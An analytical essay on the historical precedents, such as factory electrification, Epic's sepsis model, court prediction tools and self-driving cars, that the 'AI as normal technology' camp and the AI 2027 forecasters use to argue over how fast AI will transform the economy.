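# Selective historical analogies in the argument that AI is a normal technology

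## The dispute over which past events AI resembles

Proponents of the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is a "normal technology" expect it to change economies and societies over decades, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools and rearrange their work around them. They place AI among the general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computing, which spread through most of the economy and prompt further inventions. Other forecasters think that AI will probably be able to do virtually all human cognitive work within about ten years, and that very large changes will follow soon after. Both camps use historical precedents as guides to how AI will develop or spread, and much of their dispute is about which precedents are suitable.

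### Two texts of April 2025

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the others' material into a readable story.

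In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up the research further. The scenario measures this feedback loop with a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of ordinary progress in AI algorithms that the company makes in one week with AI's help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. It rises to 4 in March 2027, when OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply, and to about 50 in September. By December the company has an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. AI 2027 predicts that the effects of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed those of the Industrial Revolution.

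The dates in AI 2027 are less certain than the story suggests. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later (Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030). They also thought it plausible that the events of 2027 would run up to about five times slower or faster. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and they did not derive their dates from history. They called superhuman AI in 2027 a larger departure from past case studies than a third world war would be. This side of the dispute therefore relies less on precedents.

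Twelve days later, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their thesis partly describes current AI and partly advises how to treat it, but its central prediction is that transformative economic and social effects will take decades. This is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that when the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025.

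Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects would come slowly even if capabilities kept advancing fast. They do not think AI is weak, and their forecast does not require its progress to stall. In the guide, they write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore change people's minds about their thesis. Most news about what models can do does not count for or against it, so the case for it must rest entirely on what happens after a capable model exists.

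Alexander replied for the *AI 2027* team that summer in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor thought he mostly talked past them, but the two groups published a joint statement of what they agreed on in November 2025.

### The forecasters' current dates

The team has since moved its dates later, then earlier. A July 2025 revision of the *AI 2027* forecast pushed the median back by a year and a half. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

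The latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dates from 10 November 2026. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This is close to what others call strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive work as well as top humans or better, and faster and more cheaply. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put only a 50% chance on the superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029.

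This jump came mainly from a single report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Under their own most aggressive model, that had less than a 4% chance of happening. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and the forecasters published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Cruder extrapolations from other data, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, gave them dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. The forecast therefore has some support beyond METR's estimate, though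 its exact timing depends heavily on that estimate.

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the other camp's position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, writing that the speed of human and organisational change will hold back the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. The two posts contradict each other less than one might expect, because Lifland and colleagues predict when a kind of AI will exist inside laboratories, whereas Kapoor and colleagues describe how quickly everyone else can reorganise their institutions around it.

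### Four stages between a model and its effects

The case for a long wait comes from the theory of how innovations spread. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. The first two make up the development of AI. The last two make up its diffusion, meaning the spread of actual use and the changes in work, organisations and law that use requires. A company can make a product available to users in a day, but diffusion takes longer, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that each stage has its own speed limit.

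**Capabilities** are what AI models can do. Narayanan's example is the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In passages of the essay that Alexander quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capabilities are limited by the need to learn some things from experiments on people and organisations, from drug trials to economic policies. They think societies probably will not let anyone scale up such experiments quickly. They also worry that researchers crowd around popular ideas. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers.

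**Products** turn a capability into something people can use, such as a code editor with a language model inside it. Developers can't tell from a model's test scores whether the product is useful, so they have to try it under real conditions. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave two reasons why this causes delay: developers must wait for the failures they need to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

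**Early adoption** begins when individuals start using the product, and its pace depends on how quickly they learn. The guide reports that nearly a year after the first "thinking" models came out, hardly anyone was using these models, which reason at length before they answer. But use rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the type of model for the user, so a change in the product removed much of the delay at once.

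**Adaptation**, the slow stage, consists of structural, organisational and legal changes, which often require many parties to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it. Their best-known precedent, the electrification of factories, also belongs to this stage, because owners gained little from electric motors until they had reorganised their factories around them.

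Slow diffusion could delay the benefits of AI without slowing AI development. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. Alexander disputes this claim more strongly than any other. He argues that the adopters who matter for AI research are the AI companies, which face little regulation, know the tools better than anyone and already use their own latest models. If the feedback loop runs inside one company, cautious adopters elsewhere, such as hospitals, cannot slow it down. As for knowledge that AI can get only from the real world, he thinks today's AI needs so much data because it learns inefficiently, and he sees no reason why later systems could not learn from far less.

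Narayanan (2026) has since qualified his claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, he said the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI systems. Ten months earlier, he and Kapoor had applied the thesis even to self-improving AI, arguing that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it. He still denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But the newer wording concedes something to the forecasters, because whether the old precedents still apply now depends on whether the disputed discontinuity occurs.

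### The complaint about selection

The forecasters object that the precedents for slowness are a skewed selection, and that anyone who samples only slow technologies will conclude that technology is slow. The objection is spread across several texts, but it is roughly that Narayanan and Kapoor took their slow cases from places where anyone would expect slowness, such as hospitals and courts, and passed over the fast ones. Alexander says they are "only looking at the most conservative actors", when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. His main fast case is AI itself, which appears to him to be the fastest-spreading technology ever, and his evidence includes a survey in which 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. Kokotajlo points to the wartime conversion of factories, when industry changed what it made under government pressure. Alexander also compares species,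 arguing that Mozart was plainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and that a forecaster who had seen only tree shrews would need to know that someone like Mozart was coming.

Alexander makes a more general version of the argument using the COVID-19 pandemic. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who in March 2020 divided opinion about the new virus into "growthers", who extrapolated the curve of infections, and "base-raters", who trusted the usual course of events. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups the new one. Base-raters go wrong when their reference class contains nothing much like the new case. Alexander was arguing about whether to prepare for uncertain risks, not about the speed of adoption, but the same reasoning applies.

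*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by a critic outside the team, makes a related objection. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from saying that AI's effects will arrive gradually to saying that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from there to calling it normal. The critic accepts that the effects may well be gradual at first.

Critics can fairly say that Narayanan and Kapoor discount fast cases more readily than slow ones, but not that they left the fast cases out. Their essay mentions AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games in hours, and a survey in which generative AI spread faster than personal computers had. They discount the first because games are easy to simulate and mistakes in them do no harm, and the second because counting users ignores how much each person uses the technology.

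They also have a defence that does not depend on how many cases fall on each side. In the guide they deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The core of the thesis, they say, is a causal account of how capabilities turn into effects. On that reading factory electrification illustrates a mechanism, and a single clear illustration might do. I doubt whether this

 rescues the word "decades", though. A mechanism can explain why there is a delay without settling whether it lasts four years or forty. The length has to come from cases, and there the choice of cases matters a good deal.

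The fast cases may also have been selected to fit the argument. Alexander himself asks whether it is unfair to single out COVID-19 when other scares, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, came to nothing. He answers that he only wants people to use the best tools they have for decisions under uncertainty, and not to act as if uncertainty meant safety. That is a reasonable answer about preparing for disasters, but it does not help with the question of speed, because a hand-picked fast case is no better as evidence than a hand-picked slow one.

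### What a precedent carries over

Someone who draws a historical analogy claims that a past case and a present case share certain features, and concludes that some further property of the past case will also hold for the present one. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They treat the present as a similarly early point in a long technological change, and conclude that nobody can see past the next phase of AI.

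Alexander used the same comparison to estimate a timescale. Some 50 to 100 years separated industrialisation from electrification, so he guessed that Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar interval before anything stranger than their "normal" world arrives, and he said this was a guess. They had used the comparison only to make a point about unpredictability. It might be sound for that purpose and still be useless for estimating the length of the interval.

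In this dispute the property is usually some kind of speed, but the precedents concern different kinds, and some concern shifts in power instead.

| Past case | Who uses it | What it is about | What they infer about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Narayanan and Kapoor | Speed of invention | AI improves slowly where mistakes are dangerous |
| Factory electrification | Narayanan and Kapoor | Speed of adoption | Large gains wait until people reorganise their work |
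| Prediction tools in courts and hospitals | Narayanan and Kapoor | Speed of adoption | Caution delays use where errors cost most |
| ChatGPT and similar systems | Alexander | Speed of adoption | People take up AI without waiting for their institutions |
| Wartime factory conversion | Kokotajlo | Speed of physical production | Industry can switch to new products quickly |
| Humans among other species | Alexander, with Mozart and the tree shrew | Shifts in power | A large enough gap in intelligence outweighs finer comparisons |

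Many of these cases do not conflict, because they concern different kinds of speed. Wartime production has no bearing on whether a hospital will trust a machine's diagnosis, and the growth of ChatGPT does not show how fast researchers will improve the next model. To infer one kind of speed from another, the forecasters need the further premise that sufficiently capable AI would speed up everything else. Alexander states this premise outright, arguing that laboratories with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise in their guide, arguing that better technical design cannot overcome bottlenecks outside the AI system. Most of the precedents in the table cannot settle this disagreement, because in those cases people had to remove the obstacles to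 the technology. The rise of humans comes closest to a test, since humans removed the obstacles to their own expansion.

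## Factory electrification

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay, and the electrification of American factories is their main example of a technology whose benefits were delayed until people reorganised around it. The history comes largely from two works. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Devine used engineers' reports from the time to trace how factories moved from steam to electric motors. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the same episode to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow had put it, one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that electricity had once been just as hard to detect in those statistics.

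### The figures

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. David starts slightly earlier, with generating stations in New York and London by 1881. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* repeats his main point, that a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

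Devine compiled the figures a year before his article, in the memorandum *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The table shows each source's share of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories (steam turbines and internal combustion engines make up the remainder) and two productivity measures, both set to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Steam engines | Water | Electric motors | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
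|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 64% | 36% | none | 100 | 100 |
| 1889 | 78% | 21% | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 81% | 13% | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 65% | 7% | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 39% | 3% | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 16% | 1% | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% between 1919 and 1929. In the second decade, factories increased their output by almost two-thirds with slightly fewer hours of work and only about 8% more capital. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, but it rose in that decade.

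Electrification explains only part of the faster growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. By David's measure, annual growth was about five percentage points higher than in the previous decade, and he attributed about half of that increase to the spread of electric motors. Devine's memorandum also describes the rise of large companies run by salaried managers, who coordinated the flow of goods from one plant to the next. Over about five years in the early 1920s, Ford cut the time from ore at the mine to a finished car from 14 days to 3.4.

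### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these to shorter countershafts and then to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use. Contemporary estimates of the power lost to friction in turning the shafting range from a third to three-quarters of the engine's output. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

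The first electric factories kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors stood in the basement beside the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Manufacturers then thought of electricity as a way to bring power to the building.

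In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed using electricity to distribute power inside the factory as well. Under his scheme, which engineers called group drive, each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. A manager could shut down one department while another worked overtime, and architects could design buildings that long shafts would have made impractical, such as the Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory, which had six wings at right angles to the main block. Yet group drive typically saved only 20 to 25% of the coal, and the machines in each cluster still depended on a shared shaft.

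Finally, manufacturers gave every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. In the 1890s most engineers had advised against this for all but the largest machines, because an individual motor has to handle its machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor only has to handle the group's average load. Unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity. It offered a slight advantage at best when only the cost of power was counted.

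Factories gained mainly from what owners could do once the shafts were gone, not from cheaper power. Fuel or purchased electricity made up between 0.5% and 3% of a product's cost, and the full cost of driving the machines was probably about 5%, so even a very large saving on power could not have transformed manufacturing. Without shafts, owners could place machines in the order of the work, so that workers carried materials shorter distances. Overhead cranes could move through space that belts had filled. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its floor. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a growing company could add a department without stopping production to rehang shafts. Buying a motor did not bring these benefits by itself, so a factory that kept its old layout gained little.

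Devine places the general spread of unit drive in the 1920s, just when productivity jumped. The timing suggests a link, but nobody collected comprehensive data on how factories distributed power, so Devine had to infer the date from debates in engineering journals, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities. In 1926 a General Electric engineer could say only that individual motors "seem to predominate" in newly installed equipment.

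### What Narayanan and Kapoor infer

IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* paraphrases the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. For nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, electric dynamos were widespread but their effect did not appear in productivity statistics. The gains were delayed because owners had to change factory layout, the organisation of work, process control, and hiring and training, not because they were stubborn. They could learn how to make these changes only through long experiments across many industries. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's large gains will likewise come only after organisations change, and that this will take decades.

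In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan uses electrification to illustrate changes to organisations and business models. He adds that "in other cases" diffusion requires new laws, norms and institutions. The factory case is evidence about what happens inside firms, but it provides little evidence about regulators.

Narayanan's AI counterpart to the redesigned factory is business software. In a conversation that O'Reilly published, he imagined AI that could build complex business software from a written request. Software companies would then have no reason to sell thousands of clients the same product and make each client adjust its work to fit. Developers could instead sit down with each client, or even each team, and generate software for its needs. Narayanan thinks this change will take decades, largely regardless of how fast AI improves. He may be right,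 but he is extrapolating from cases like the factories, and nobody has yet observed the whole process he describes.

### Did each factory wait forty years?

The national productivity figures combine the time before a factory adopts electricity with the time between adopting it and benefiting from it, so they cannot be used to measure either delay separately. Narayanan and Kapoor's mechanism is mostly about the second delay, since it concerns owners who have the technology but cannot yet exploit it.

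More detailed data suggest that the second delay was short. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) studied American industries county by county from 1890 to 1940. They compared industries by how much energy they had used before electrification, and counties by how close they were to early hydroelectric plants. If electricity raised productivity, the effect should have been largest in energy-intensive industries near the plants. They found rapid, long-lasting gains in output per worker, which they note contradicts the established account. They also found that capital per worker rose and organisation changed quickly, so the reorganisation itself seems not to have taken a generation.

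*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) finds that, between 1905 and 1926, North Carolina manufacturers that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. This comparison is less conclusive because better-run firms may have electrified first, but it also finds gains at individual plants before the national surge was complete.

Some of Devine's own sources fit this picture. In 1901 the Columbia University engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Many had increased their output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These men were enthusiasts, and some of their colleagues sold motors, so the numbers are probably too high. Still, if even a few factories gained that much by 1901, the benefits were available about two decades before they became visible nationally.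 They took that long to show because few factories had switched, and electric motors supplied 5% of factory power in 1899. Steam followed a similar pattern. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains came only after 1830 because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy.

The usual account is therefore only partly right. Attaching a motor to old shafts did little, and the large gains depended on a new layout. But much of the forty years seems to have passed before factories adopted motors, so a typical owner did not necessarily spend decades working out how to use motors they had already bought. The relevance of the case to AI depends on what caused the delay in adoption.

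### The causes of the delay, and whether AI shares them

Few manufacturers would write off machinery that still worked. Utilities found it easier to sell to companies building new factories. One Maine shoe factory still drove its line shafts with a motor until 1962. According to Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's paper, firms also kept old shafts running alongside new motors. The machines were another obstacle because toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their models to individual motors.

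This cause is much weaker for AI software that arrives over the internet. A law firm can subscribe to a chatbot without demolishing anything. Its old databases and programs may be hard for an AI system to use, much like a lathe built for a belt in an electrified factory, but software is generally cheaper to alter. The old problem applies almost unchanged to robots and other AI that needs new machinery, because the owner of a working assembly line has good reason to run it until it wears out.

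Electricity was cheap for small users before large ones. In 1891 a small workshop could rent power for about $6 per horsepower a month, and five horsepower cost no more than the wages of the man who would have tended a steam engine. Small steam engines burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while the largest burned as little as 1.5, so big factories did not have the same reason to switch. Electricity prices fell as utilities adopted steam turbines, which became the main type of generating engine around 1917.

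Companies usually sell AI software by subscription or usage, and a small trial costs little. Price might hold back work that keeps a model running for days, but it seems unlikely to delay ordinary office use for decades. A robot's buyer also has to pay for the robot, and an expensive machine that is idle half the time can be a bad purchase even if its software is free.

In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919, utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of it. The change was especially important for small manufacturers, many of whom could not afford a power plant and had rented power from a turning shaft along with their floor space.

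AI software uses networks that already exist. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has removed a bottleneck, though they think it has probably made diffusion only "slightly faster". The closest equivalent to a missing grid is a shortage of computing capacity. O'Reilly points to shortages of AI chips, data centres and electricity, which can limit total AI use but do not prevent a firm from starting. Robots would need a build-out more like that of the original grid, with factories to make them and workshops to repair them.

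Arranging a factory around five hundred motors took different knowledge from building a motor, and that knowledge was scarce. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes a passage in which David stressed the time it took to train experienced factory architects and electrical engineers. Sellers of electricity tried to provide the missing expertise. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation free of charge.

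AI companies have the same problem and have found much the same remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide describes OpenAI engineers working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to produce personalised advice on spraying pesticide. Know-how is scarce for both AI software and AI machinery. The most important difference from electrification is that a language model may be able to help its users work out where to use it, which a motor could not do.

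Even a factory owner with money, electricity and a good engineer had to reorganise the factory, which meant moving the machines, retraining the workers and losing some production in the meantime. Every kind of AI also requires reorganisation. An insurer that uses AI to read claims must decide who checks the results, who is responsible for mistakes and what the staff who used to read the claims will do. A firm whose AI comes with new machinery must also rearrange a building.

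Two of these five causes, money already sunk in existing plant and the missing grid, mostly do not apply to AI software, and price is at most a partial obstacle. Nobody has worked out how many of the forty years each cause accounts for, so one cannot subtract the years that do not apply and use the remainder for AI. Changing the starting date gives a rough sense of how much these causes could matter. The surge of the 1920s came about forty years after Edison's first sales in 1882. But utilities' generating capacity overtook that of all other industrial establishments only around 1914, and the surge began within about five years of that.

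That shorter count favors the forecasters too much, however, because manufacturers who bought utility power in 1915 could copy layouts that others had been testing since the 1890s, while AI's early users have no such examples. Firms still have to experiment with AI software, but they can start without waiting for a grid, and many can do so at once.

David did not assume that every such transition takes forty years. In the abstract of a companion paper, *Computer and Dynamo*, he asked readers to keep a suitably long time-frame in mind, but also to appreciate how "contingent" and "path-dependent" such transitions are, meaning that they depend on accidents and on the order of earlier choices. He later defended the parallel between electricity and computers against sceptics in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. One can accept the parallel and still doubt that the length of one transition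 predicts another's.

### Could AI plan its own reorganisation?

The forecasters could object that if factories waited for experts who knew how to redesign them, a technology that is itself an expert should shorten the wait. Strong AGI could study a company's records, propose a new division of work, simulate alternatives and train the staff. It could do this for every company at once, whereas Detroit Edison had a limited number of engineers to send out. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, makes a general form of this argument in its reply. There, Alexander expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about what it cannot do "moot".

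Narayanan and Kapoor again answer that the limits holding back progress lie outside the technology. In their guide, they argue that earlier technologies have already captured many of the easy gains, so AI seldom speeds up the part of a job that holds everything else back. The bottlenecks often come from regulation or other outside constraints. They also argue that competition in law and scientific research is so intense that higher productivity feeds an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, the case need not end any sooner.

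These are good reasons to expect delay, but factory electrification supplies little evidence for them. A factory owner in 1910 could rearrange his machines without a regulator's approval, and his rivals' motors did not cancel out the benefit of his own. He lacked capital, cheap power and expertise, and advanced AI might provide the expertise. The most prominent precedent in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weakest on the point that the forecasters emphasize most. Air traffic control, which Narayanan and Kapoor also mention, better illustrates a limit that clever planning cannot remove.

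The objection also has a gap, because many manufacturers in the 1890s did not take the good advice available to them. Spaulding made the case for group drive in 1891, and in 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for "a complete re-design of present machine tools". Yet a 1928 textbook still described building motors into the machines as only a "trend". Some of the advice was wrong, or right only for certain factories, and people found out which by trying it. An AI planner might make better first guesses and learn more from each trial, but it would still need owners willing to act on its plans, and some results would arrive only after months of operation. The factory case does not show whether these delays would add up to two years or twenty. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive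 self-improvement.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Some economists have asked whether the dynamo is the right comparison. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, sort inventions by how they affect productivity growth. The light bulb raised output per hour while people were adopting it. Once everyone had bulbs, output per hour stayed at the higher level but grew no faster than before. The electric dynamo, a general-purpose technology, affected growth for longer because it kept improving and prompted further inventions, including the reorganised factory. The compound microscope is their example of an invention of a method of invention, which makes research more efficient by improving how people observe, analyse, communicate or organise their work.

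Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. They find this an encouraging sign of how high productivity might eventually rise. AI's contribution to growth in any given year depends on how quickly the economy reaches that higher level, and they observe that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to integrate.

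This classification gives each side some support. The forecasters' scenario is essentially that AI will help to build better AI, like a microscope that helps to build better microscopes. The factory case offers no evidence about that possibility, because motors did not design motors. On timing, Baily and colleagues are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but their caution rests on the same kind of history, so it is not independent evidence that change will be slow. In their June 2026 paper, *Generative AI*, they still saw great uncertainty about how large the economic effects will be and how long they will take.

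## Prediction tools and self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor also take precedents for slow change from the history of AI itself, so critics cannot object that the technology was different. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses software that predicts what individuals will do, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, and self-driving cars. They attribute much of the delay in these cases to safety, because when mistakes can hurt people, nobody can responsibly rely on a system before learning how it fails, which takes time.

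### Old statistics in prediction software

The evidence on prediction software comes from an earlier paper that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with two colleagues, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, so that an institution can make a decision about that person. Courts, for example, use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and set bail accordingly. Other systems predict child maltreatment, job performance or loan repayment.

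Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that most of about 50 prediction tools use decades-old statistical techniques. The usual technique is regression, a formula that weights a few chosen facts about a person and adds them up. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are rare, and none of the tools use transformers, the kind of model behind chatbots. An official can read a short formula and notice a strange weight, but testers cannot anticipate everything a complex model will do when applied to new people. The US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act reinforce this caution. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's diffusion in these fields lags decades behind invention, and they expect it to stay slow wherever the stakes are high.

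But Wang and colleagues compiled the list to study whether such systems are legitimate, not to measure speed. They searched 387 sources, including New York Times articles about algorithms, papers from a machine-learning conference, and contests and datasets on the website Kaggle. An application could qualify if someone had used it, if a Kaggle dataset existed for the task, or if an academic paper mentioned the idea. They called the resulting 47 entries "potential" applications. Some may never have been used, and those are not evidence of how slowly institutions update their tools.

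The same paper suggests that old methods also survive because newer ones barely help. The credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models did only slightly better than regression, and kept regression because people could interpret it. Other researchers used a simple formula with two pieces of information about each defendant and nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137. Wang and colleagues argue that no method can predict such outcomes accurately, partly because some crimes are impulsive. An institution that rejects a complicated model because the gain is tiny is not slow to adopt a better technology, so I would hesitate to extend this case to AI that does a job much better than whatever it replaces.

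### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Wang and colleagues, Epic claimed an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83, measured as the probability that the model ranks a random patient who will develop sepsis above a random patient who will not. Guessing would score 0.5. In 2021 outside researchers measured 0.63. At the usual alert settings, the model caught 33% of cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

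One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so in Epic's tests the model was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. On a ward, an alert is most useful before the doctor suspects sepsis, when the model can't yet rely on that prescription.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that such errors are hard to catch in complex models with unrestricted inputs. But the Epic model was a penalized logistic regression, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. That method is closely related to the simple techniques that Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with modern ones. The error came from the model's inputs, and using a simple formula did not prevent it.

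Concern for safety did not delay adoption much either, since hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before outsiders showed that it worked badly. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses gradient-boosted trees, a more complex method in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. Hospitals can also tune it to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. False alarms remained a serious problem. With the new version set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next twelve hours.

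A more complex method reached over 700 hospitals in about three years, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of decades. Yet more than 100 organisations were still using the original model four years after researchers had exposed its flaws. Hospitals seem to have installed these tools quickly but taken much longer to remove a bad one. The case better supports a different part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that developers find out whether a product works only by trying it under real conditions. Epic needed four years and a public failure to produce a clearly better version.

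### Two decades of test drives

The example of self-driving cars concerns the speed of invention, not adoption. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, the drives yield better data, and engineers use the data to improve the software. AlphaZero improved through a similar loop by playing against itself. *Lab vs. Life* notes that it took three hours to become better at chess than any human in history. By contrast, Waymo's robotaxis had been in development for about twenty years by 2025 and still did not drive on freeways or in snow.

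A car company cannot let its cars crash to learn from the crashes, so it has to keep each round of testing small until it trusts the software enough for a larger one. Some faults appear only when many cars are on the road. For example, Waymo's cars once crowded into their reserved parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night, a problem that testing a single car would not have revealed.

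Alexander replies in the AI Futures Project's response that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He argues that any natural speed limit on learning to drive must therefore be very high. He blames inefficient learning for the two decades spent developing self-driving cars, and he expects later systems to learn more efficiently.

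He is probably right about learning, but a company must also show that its cars are safe, and efficient learning does less to speed that up. Wang and colleagues mention that teenagers are the most dangerous drivers of any age group. Society tolerates this, perhaps because each teenager drives only one car, whereas a flaw in a company's software is present in every car it runs. Suppose a regulator accepts one death per 100 million miles. By a standard statistical rule, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it met this limit. A hundred cars that each drove 100 miles a day would take 82 years. Ten thousand cars would take ten months. Simulations and data on minor crashes can shorten the wait, but even a system that learns efficiently would still need many miles of testing.

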